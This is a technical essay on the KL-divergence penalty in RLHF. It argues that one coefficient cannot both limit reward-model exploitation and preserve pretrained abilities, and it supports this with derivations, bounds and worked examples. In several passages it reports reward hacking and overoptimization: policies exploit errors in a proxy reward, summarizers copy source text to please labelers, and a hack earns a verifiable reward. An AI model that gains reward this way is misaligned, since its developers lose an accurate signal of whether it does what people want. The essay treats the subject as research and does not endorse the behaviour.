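# One KL coefficient, two jobs: limiting reward model exploitation and preserving pretrained capabilities

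## The training objective and the two jobs given to its KL term

Large language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, where a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. One of the main ways developers then adjust the model's behavior is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores are imperfect, and training on them can damage abilities the model already had. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and its weight is set by a single number, beta. Researchers credit the penalty with both stopping the model from exploiting errors in the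 score and preserving what it learned earlier, but it isn't obvious that one number can do both.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, and its outline is still the standard one for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its training loss for each pair of responses is

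$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response people preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. In the last step the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, and reinforcement learning pushed it toward answers that the reward model scored highly.

In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen earlier copy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. It may come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer (a verifiable reward). The gold reward stands for what people really want, and researchers use it only for evaluation.

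Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, uses a separate value network to estimate how much better or worse each choice turned out than expected, and shifts the probabilities accordingly in small steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a PPO variant without the value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

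### The objective

Both algorithms can maximize the same quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, with the KL term averaged over the same prompts. The divergence itself is

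$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. Here the trained policy comes first, so the penalty is large where the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, as Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so implementations sample responses from the policy and average the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities.

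The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into one piece per token:

$$\beta\,\log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $t$ after the prompt and the tokens before it, and $q_t$ is the probability that the reference policy gives to the same token.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference policy gave it 0.1. The log-ratio is about 1.6, so the KL penalty lowers that token's reward by about 0.16. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference does, the token gets a small bonus, although the expected log-ratio under the policy, which is the KL divergence, can't be negative. In PPO, the reward model's score is added only at the response's last token, and *Back to Basics* (2024) notes that the reward for every earlier token consists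 only of the KL term.

The per-token penalties add up, so a long response can receive a larger total penalty than a short one. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could keep a model from learning to write long chains of reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO usually adds the penalty directly to the training loss rather than to the reward. DeepSeek's implementation, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), also estimates the divergence differently, as $\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1$, which is never negative even for a single sample.

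### The optimum, and what beta does to it

The objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,/\,Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short. Divide the objective by $-\beta$, and maximizing it becomes minimizing the average of $\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\frac{r}{\beta}$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this average into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second part doesn't depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the result as Bayes' rule: the reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior.

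The effect of beta is easiest to see by comparing two responses, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

If $a$ scores one unit higher than $b$, a beta of 10 multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by about 1.1, a beta of 1 by 2.7, and a beta of 0.1 by about 22,000. The optimum approaches the reference policy as beta grows. As beta shrinks toward zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response that the reference policy could produce. A response with zero reference probability stays at zero for any positive beta, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

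The reward in these formulas is the proxy reward, so a one-unit scoring error in favour of a bad response multiplies its odds by the same factor as one unit of real merit would. Raising beta therefore weakens the effect of scoring errors and accurate scores alike. Any selective protection against exploits has to come from the reference policy, which helps if it already assigns them low probability.

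Real training often stops well short of this optimum. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scaled their rewards to a variance of one and used a beta of 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. With those values, the formula would multiply the odds of one response over another by about 300 trillion if its reward were one standard deviation higher. In a test where they knew the true reward and could estimate the optimum, PPO was still clearly below it after two million samples, and longer training closed most of the gap. Where a run ends up therefore depends on the length of training and the scale of the reward as well as on beta.

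### What the term was for

KL penalties of this form come from optimal control, where work in the mid-2000s studied agents that maximize reward while staying near a default behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to pretrained sequence models, using recurrent networks that generated melodies and text descriptions of molecules. Each network first learned from data, then trained on hand-written rewards, such as rules of music theory, with a fixed copy of the original network as the reference. They aimed to improve the output while "maintaining information originally learned from data, as well as sample diversity", and objected that reinforcement learning in earlier work had overwritten the pretrained policy.

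The same paper also describes the other job, limiting reward exploitation, though with less emphasis. It notes that hand-written rewards often can't be fully trusted and that the data-trained model offers a second, also imperfect, guide. The capability it sought to preserve was fairly narrow by today's standards. A melody network had to keep writing plausible melodies, which was the same task the reward addressed. The paper didn't consider abilities on unrelated tasks.

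Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model for three purposes. First, it was meant to act as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy's outputs varied. Second, it was meant to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, since a reward model trained on one kind of text may score very different text inaccurately. Third, in tasks where the model continued a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, human labelers judged only the style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

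That third purpose partly explains why one penalty seemed enough. They expected that optimizing the sentiment score without a constraint would produce incoherent continuations. Cheerful but incoherent text exploits the score and also shows that the model has stopped using its pretrained ability to write sensible prose. Because the two failures are the same event on a task like this, a penalty that prevents one also prevents the other.

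Two later papers did not list coherence among the KL term's purposes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that the term "serves two purposes", deterring the policy from collapsing to a single mode and keeping outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Neither purpose is to retain other abilities. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave one reason for the KL term, to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model, and used a separate term on pretraining data to counter performance losses on public benchmarks.

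Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the motivation for the penalty was "not widely understood", and their account of it doesn't quite match either job. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single best response, or on the few that tie for best. This happens even if the reward is perfect, so it isn't exploitation. They concede that for translation or summarization one might want only the best output, though keeping the whole distribution still has benefits. Preventing this loss of variety is better treated as a third effect of the coefficient.

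Recent descriptions still disagree about the purpose of the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies it by reward-model errors alone. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that setting beta to zero makes catastrophic forgetting possible. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists both purposes, "preserving prior knowledge from the reference policy and mitigating reward hacking", with one beta to control the strength.

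### Ziegler's adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let beta vary. After each step $t$ the controller compares the measured divergence, $d_t$, with a target, $d^*$, and adjusts beta:

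$$e_t=\frac{d_t}{d^*}-1,\qquad \beta_{t+1}=(1+0.1\,e_t)\,\beta_t.$$

A cap keeps the error $e_t$ between −0.2 and 0.2.

With a target of 10 and a measured divergence of 9, the error is −0.1 and beta falls by 1%. With a measured divergence of 15, the raw error of 0.5 exceeds the cap, so beta rises by the maximum of 2%. At that rate, beta doubles in about 35 steps.

They set the target at 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive sentiment (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the trained policy is about 22,000 times as likely under that policy as under the reference. For summarization they went back to constant coefficients, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

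The controller makes runs comparable, but it replaces a fixed weight with a fixed amount of drift, measured as the divergence between the trained policy and the reference. This is still a single setting, so it serves both jobs only if the same amount of drift suits both. Practitioners later mostly abandoned the controller. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes a return to a small constant beta or, in many recipes for reasoning models, the removal of the KL term.

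### The reference policy and PPO's own limit

PPO also limits policy updates by clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. In each round, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy, records their token probabilities, and then makes several updates on the same samples. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the recorded one. Once the ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that would improve the objective, moving it further no longer increases the objective. Schulman and colleagues wanted clipping to prevent destructively large updates. On seven simulated robot tasks, the clipped version reached an average normalized score of 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no limit on updates.

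They also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, doubling or halving its coefficient whenever the divergence was too far from a target. This did somewhat worse than clipping, scoring 0.74 at its best setting. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) later show in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample can reproduce the gradient of clipping exactly.

PPO's limit differs from the penalty in the RLHF objective in the policy it measures from, not in the form of the restraint. The penalty measures from the original model, while PPO's limit measures from the policy at the start of the current round, which changes after each round. Many small permitted steps can therefore add up to a very large distance from the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that PPO's limit slows this drift indirectly, but the limit sets no bound on the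 total.

The reference policy can also change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001, replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. After each replacement, capabilities the model had already lost no longer counted toward the penalty.

He and colleagues argue that requiring the policy to stay close to both the original model and its own recent version restricts it more as those two move apart, because the region close to both shrinks. They instead used a weighted mix of two KL penalties, one toward each model, and compared it with standard PPO on helpfulness prompts. With a language model as judge, the share of wins over the original model rose from 81% with standard PPO to 88% with the mix, or 90% when they also kept clipping. The penalty toward the recent version stabilizes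 updates, but the penalty toward the original model still has to both limit reward model exploitation and preserve pretrained capabilities.

### When one coefficient is enough

Exploitation here means that a policy gains proxy reward through errors in that reward, without a matching gain in what people want. Past some point the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls, a stage known as overoptimization. Ziegler's summarization models show how slippery this can be. Their best-trained models copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, and labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% and 84% of the time. The researchers had wanted something else, and suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it is quick to check. All this happened with the KL penalty switched on. (Copying did keep the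 summaries accurate, so the labelers weren't simply wrong.)

Forgetting means getting worse at things the model could do before the current training, and researchers measure it on tasks outside that training. Early versions of InstructGPT, for example, did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and at translating from French. Forgetting and reward model exploitation can each happen without the other. A model could learn arithmetic from a flawless answer checker and still lose some of its French, or it could learn to exploit a reward model's errors without getting worse at French.

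Suppose a developer sets one ceiling on exploitation and another on forgetting. If both shrink steadily as beta grows, some value of beta will always meet both ceilings, because a large enough beta returns the reference policy almost unchanged. But that model has also learned almost nothing, so it matters how much learning is lost in meeting the ceilings. If limiting exploitation requires a beta of at least 0.02 and limiting forgetting requires at least 0.2 (invented figures), a single coefficient has to be at least 0.2, ten times what is needed for exploitation alone. One coefficient suffices only if some value of beta meets both ceilings without needless loss of learning, meaning that no other method could meet the same ceilings and reach a higher gold reward.

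Exploitation also does not always shrink steadily as beta increases. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a small experiment with verifiable rewards in which some answers earned the reward legitimately and others by a hack. In one condition, training had lowered the hacks' share of rewarded answers by about 0.10 from the base model's level. Raising beta to 0.3 eliminated that improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the base model's mix of legitimate and hacked successes, which helps only if that mix has fewer hacks than the one training would otherwise have reached.

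## Why a penalty on training prompts need not protect other abilities

The KL term in the training objective is an average over the training prompts. If a developer trains a model on arithmetic, the penalty compares the new and old models' answers only on arithmetic problems. The model's French can still change, because both skills depend on the same parameters and every arithmetic update moves them. A single beta is supposed to limit both exploitation, which depends on how the model's answers change on the training prompts, and forgetting, which depends on how they change on other prompts.

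### Where each failure happens

A policy starts exploiting the proxy reward on the training prompts. It can gain from an error in the proxy only by producing a response that the proxy scores too highly, and during training it responds only to training prompts. The KL penalty applies to those same responses, so it acts where exploitation begins, though the exploitation may later generalize to other prompts.

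The KL penalty is computed on training prompts, but forgetting appears in answers to prompts from other tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, describe this as a mismatch between what the penalty measures and what causes forgetting. They trained vision-language models on several tasks in sequence and found that the usual penalty slowed the learning of new tasks without reliably protecting old ones.

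The problem also occurs in supervised fine-tuning. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions with an added KL penalty on the training responses. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gave no reliable trade-off between learning and retention. Weak penalties left forgetting roughly unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the earlier abilities.

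A KL penalty can protect other abilities much better when it is applied to prompts that exercise them. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks. They then penalized changes in the model's outputs on those examples, using a large coefficient of 10. The model kept its full performance on the earlier tasks, though the researchers add that it also needs enough spare capacity for the new material.

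### A bound on what an old task can lose

Luo and colleagues prove which drift matters for an old task. Write $\tilde\pi$ for the policy before the new training, $\pi$ for the policy after it, and $\eta$ for the expected reward on the old task. The bound is

$$|\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi)|\;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D}.$$

$B$ is the largest difference in reward between two responses to the same old-task prompt, and $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens. $D$ is the KL divergence from the old policy's next-token distribution to the new one's, with the old policy as the first argument, averaged over token positions, responses and prompts. The prompts come from the old task, and the old policy generates the responses.

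The proof starts with a single prompt. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the old and new policies' distributions over whole responses. The rewards for that prompt span a range of at most $B$, so the two expected rewards can differ by at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance:

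$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

We then average over prompts. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the loss on the whole task is at most $B$ times the square root of half the average KL. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the average KL between whole responses is a sum of $H$ token-level terms, which equals $H\cdot D$. Substituting this gives the bound.

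Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, responses have at most 200 tokens, and $D$ is 0.0001. Accuracy on the old task can then fall by at most $\sqrt{100\times0.0001}=0.1$. If $D$ is 0.01, the bound is 1, which allows any drop in accuracy. With reasoning traces of up to 20,000 tokens, the bound is already 1 when $D$ is 0.0001. A model can also have a large $D$ without forgetting anything, if it gives the same answers in different words. I would therefore use the bound to decide where to measure drift, not as a practical guarantee.

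The training penalty has the new policy first in the KL divergence, the opposite order from the bound, but this matters less than the difference in prompts. Total variation distance is symmetric, so the argument also works with the new policy first and responses sampled from it. There is no similar way to replace old-task prompts with training prompts. On the training prompts themselves, the same argument limits how far the gold reward can fall, however wrong the proxy is. The ordinary penalty therefore gives a loose guarantee against exploitation on training prompts, but no guarantee against forgetting on other prompts.

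### When drift on training prompts can stand in

Luo and colleagues conclude that KL on the current task can replace KL on the old one only when the two data distributions are sufficiently close. "Close" could mean, for example, that no prompt is more than $k$ times as frequent in the old task as in the training data. The average KL on old-task prompts is then at most $k$ times the average on training prompts. If a tenth of the training prompts come from the old task, $k$ is at most 10. If some old-task prompts never appear in training, no finite $k$ exists, so this bound gives no guarantee.

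The two kinds of drift may still move together, because the tasks share parameters. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL measured on the new task reliably predicted forgetting across training methods. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a less consistent pattern in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one training dataset, but on another, BioASQ, the correlation between KL and forgetting of instruction following was often negative. Each correlation rested on only six data points, so this is weak evidence against the pattern, but developers still shouldn't assume it holds for a new task.

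### The direction and the reference

Researchers call the KL divergence "reverse" when the trained policy comes first and "forward" when the reference comes first. Reverse KL is well suited to limiting exploitation. Suppose a policy raises the probability of an exploiting response from 0.001 to 0.5 and lowers the probability of every other response proportionally. The reverse KL is about 2.8 nats, while the forward KL is about 0.7.

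Forward KL is better for retention. Suppose the reference gives a useful kind of answer 10% of the time and the trained policy never gives it, again keeping the other answers in proportion. Forward KL is then infinite, but reverse KL is only 0.105 nats because it averages over the answers the trained policy still produces.

The two jobs can also call for different reference models. A reference for limiting exploitation should rarely produce exploits and should write the kind of text the reward model scores accurately, which favours the supervised fine-tuned model. A reference for preserving an ability must still have that ability. If supervised fine-tuning has already damaged a model's translation, a penalty toward the fine-tuned model keeps the policy near the damaged version. The pretrained model might be a better reference for translation, but it may not follow instructions, and its text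 may be unlike anything the reward model was trained to score.

An imperfect reference also holds back the learning of the new task. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this by splitting the forward KL into three parts. Let $Z$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be its distributions over correct and incorrect answers. Then

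$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)={}&\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(Z_{\text{ref}})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(Z)\big)\\&+Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^+)\\&+(1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^-),\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathrm{Bern}(Z)$ is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $Z$. The top line penalizes any change in the share of correct answers, including an improvement, and the bottom line ties the policy to the reference's mix of mistakes. Only the middle line preserves the reference's range of correct answers. The method in the paper, CoKL, keeps that line alone and applies it to a separate set of prompts that the reference has answered correctly at least once.

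How much an imperfect reference lowers the policy's accuracy depends heavily on beta. With the usual reverse KL and a reference that is right 30% of the time, the optimal policy is right 76% of the time at a beta of 0.5 and 99.99% at a beta of 0.1. This matters most if preserving pretrained capabilities requires a large beta.

### A worked example with two prompts

In an invented example, the reference policy gives an ordinary response to a training prompt with probability 0.9, a good one with probability 0.099 and an exploiting one with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The optimal policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient.

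At a beta of 0.8, the three products are 0.900, 0.346 and 0.043. After rescaling, the good response has a probability of 0.268 and the exploit 0.033, so the expected gold reward is $0.268-2\times0.033$, or about 0.20. Lowering beta to 0.5 raises the exploit's probability to 0.198 and the expected proxy reward from 0.37 to 0.95, but reduces the expected gold reward to −0.04.

The other prompt is outside the training set, and the policy initially answers it correctly with probability 0.9. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by $c/\beta$, where $c$ measures how strongly training on the first prompt interferes with the second. This form is based on the optimum on the training prompt, where log-odds also shift in proportion to $1/\beta$. With $c=1$ and $\beta=0.8$, training divides the initial odds of 9:1 by $e^{1.25}$, leaving about 2.6:1, or an accuracy of 0.72.

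| Beta | Gold reward, flawed proxy | Gold reward, corrected proxy | Accuracy on the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With the flawed proxy, a beta of about 0.8 gives nearly the highest gold reward possible on the training prompt. A developer who wants at least 85% accuracy on the other prompt needs a beta of about 2.2, which cuts the gold reward from 0.20 to 0.14. Whether this conflict arises depends on $c$, which can't be determined from the rewards or probabilities on the training prompt. At a beta of 0.8, accuracy on the other prompt would be 89% if $c$ were 0.1 and 17% if $c$ were 3. If $c$ were negative, training would improve accuracy on the other prompt.

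If we correct the exploit's proxy reward from 3 to −2, so that the proxy and gold rewards agree, and keep $c$ at 1, lowering $\beta$ always improves the expected gold reward on the training prompt. This is because the slope of the expected reward with respect to $1/\beta$ equals the variance of the reward, which can't be negative. Accuracy on the other prompt still falls exactly as before, so a perfect reward removes the need for a penalty against exploitation but doesn't reduce forgetting.

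The $c/\beta$ rule is the weakest part of the example, because real networks need not follow it and training often stops before the optimum. But under most other rules, the two best values of $\beta$ would still coincide only by luck, since one depends on the proxy's errors and the other on interference between tasks.

### Forward and reverse KL in a two-mode model

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) studied how forgetting depends on the direction of KL to explain why reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL from the training data to the model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL from the model to the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Here "forward" and "reverse" refer to the KL between the model and its training target, not between the model and the reference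 policy.

They simulated this with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another a new task. When the policy was a single bell curve that had to move, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than reverse KL, with the policy losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve rather than 0.70. When the policy had two bell curves, one of them already on the old knowledge, reverse KL caused less forgetting. It left the old curve largely intact, while the policy lost 0.12 of the overlap under forward KL.

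In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove theorems about the two-curve case. Their target is a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, with a share $\alpha$ for old behaviour and $1-\alpha$ for new behaviour. The model is also a mixture, with a share $w$ on its old component. They distinguish mass forgetting, where the best $w$ is zero, from drift of the old component itself.

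When a model is trained with forward KL on only new data, the unique optimum is mass forgetting, where the model puts no probability on old outputs. This holds even if the model's old and new components are both already exactly right, because any probability on old outputs is taken from the new ones. If the two components don't overlap and the new one is right, the loss is $\log\frac{1}{1-w}$, where $w$ is the weight on the old component. The loss is 0.69 at $w=0.5$ and zero at $w=0$. This is consistent with the earlier point that forward KL suits retention. Forward KL makes the model cover the distribution in its first argument, which here contains only new data.

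With reverse KL toward the full mixture, the optimum has $w=\alpha$. An already correct old component also barely moves if the two behaviours are well separated. The pull on it depends on the chance of attributing an old output to the new component. Under the target mixture, that chance is at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;e^{-\delta^2/8},$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the two means in units of their spread. For an even mixture, the limit is 0.30 at a distance of 2 and 0.006 at a distance of 6.

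The favourable result for reverse KL assumes that the target already contains the old behaviour in the desired amount. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that KL-regularized reinforcement learning can have such a target, but their example uses a reward built from the ratio of the desired mixture to the reference. There is no reason to expect a reward for correct arithmetic to take that form.

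With an ordinary reward, the amount retained depends on beta. For components that don't overlap, they derive the share of old behaviour in the target from a fixed reference and a constant reward for each component. If the old share is 0.9 in the reference and new behaviour earns one unit more reward, the old share falls to 0.55 at a beta of 0.5 and to 0.0004 at a beta of 0.1. Neither case is mass forgetting by their definition, because the share stays above zero, but in the second case a user would almost never see the old behaviour.

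They also analyze an objective that favours high-reward outputs more aggressively and includes a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. If the components don't overlap, any positive penalty preserves some old behaviour. If they are overlapping Gaussians, the optimal share of old behaviour is still zero when the penalty is below a certain threshold.

A larger limitation is that the theoretical model has no prompts. Old and new behaviours compete within one distribution of outputs, so a KL penalty always covers both. A language model receives French and arithmetic questions as separate prompts, and the penalty may cover only the arithmetic ones. The theorems describe how behaviours compete when the objective includes all of them, so they don't show that a penalty on arithmetic prompts will protect French.

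Their account of replay, which mixes old examples into training, also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. With forward KL, replay has to change the training data. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data is old, the model's optimal share of old outputs is exactly $\lambda$. Mixing old outputs into the model's distribution instead only sets a minimum share, and the part that training can adjust still goes to zero.

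With reverse KL toward the full mixture, replay leaves the optimum unchanged but makes the updates more reliable. If the model now produces the old behaviour only 1% of the time, a batch of 64 samples contains none of it about 53% of the time, and the update is then computed as if the new behaviour were the only one. Drawing 10% of the samples from the old distribution cuts that chance to about 0.06%. Reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient the same, and no weight exceeds 1.11.

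### Why equal betas can mean different penalties

Values of beta are hard to compare across experiments, even when the prompts and the reference are the same. Training programs estimate the KL from samples, and they differ in which estimator they use and where they put it. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. DeepSeek's formula, which is never negative, is known as K3. Both give the correct KL on average, but training follows the gradient, which can be wrong even when the average value is correct.

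*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) derives the gradients for K1 and K3, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. When the policy trains on its own fresh samples, only K1 in the reward, the usual PPO arrangement, gives the correct gradient for reverse KL. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so at any beta it adds noise without restraining the policy. With K3 in the reward, training partially or completely collapsed at every beta tested, from 0.05 to 1.

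GRPO puts K3 in the loss, which trains stably but penalizes departures from the reference differently than K1 in the reward does. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the factors that multiply beta in the update. The factor is $\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ with K1 in the reward and $1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$ with K3 in the loss. If the policy makes an output 100 times as likely as the reference did, the K1 factor is 4.6 and the K3 factor is 0.99. If it makes the output a tenth as likely, the K1 factor is −2.3 and the K3 factor is −9.

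When used in the loss, K3 is therefore weak against outputs whose probability has risen far above the reference, as happens in a successful exploit. It is strong when the policy has almost stopped producing something the reference produced. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient matches that of token-level forward KL. GRPO's penalty is thus closer to the KL direction that suits retention, though it still applies only to training prompts.

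Changing the KL estimator can affect accuracy as much as doubling beta. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. With K1 in the reward, accuracy on a 500-problem test was 64.0% at a beta of 0.05 and 61.4% at 0.1. With K3 in the loss and a beta of 0.05, it was 61.3%.

Reward scaling adds another difference. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO implementations typically normalize the reward and the KL penalty together, while GRPO normalizes only the reward. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying beta by that standard deviation. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, a GRPO beta of 0.1 is equivalent to a beta of 0.05 with unnormalized rewards on a prompt the model gets right half the time, and to 0.014 on one it gets right 2% of the time.

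## How the coefficient affects reward model exploitation

The same beta can produce very different policies, so most studies of exploitation plot the gold reward against measured drift and treat beta as one way of controlling that drift. Later work builds on the curve from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### A gold reward that rises and then falls

The OpenAI researchers needed more preference labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced human labelers with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. As training went on, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell.

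For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward over the initial policy fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the runs. The same $a$ worked for every size of proxy, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The researchers attribute $b$ mostly to the reward model's failures on text unlike its training data. (The formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training.)

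The slope of the curve is $a-b\log d-b$. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

$$d=e^{a/b-1},$$

where the gain is $b\,d$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak is at $d=4.5$, or about 20 nats of KL. If a better reward model lowers $b$ to 0.3, the peak moves to $d=10.3$, or about 106 nats. These values are illustrative, but they show how strongly the best amount of drift depends on the quality of the reward model.

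Too much drift also loses more of the possible gain than too little. Stopping at 20 nats with the better reward model gives up about 20% of the gain available at its peak, while continuing to 106 nats with the worse one gives up about 62%.

We can roughly convert these distances into betas by assuming that the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimal policy then has a drift of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $\sigma=1$, the peak at 20 nats corresponds to a beta of about 0.16 and the peak at 106 nats to about 0.07. Real runs will differ, because they often stop short of the optimum and rewards may not follow a normal distribution that far into the tail.

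Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's. The gap between its proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same.

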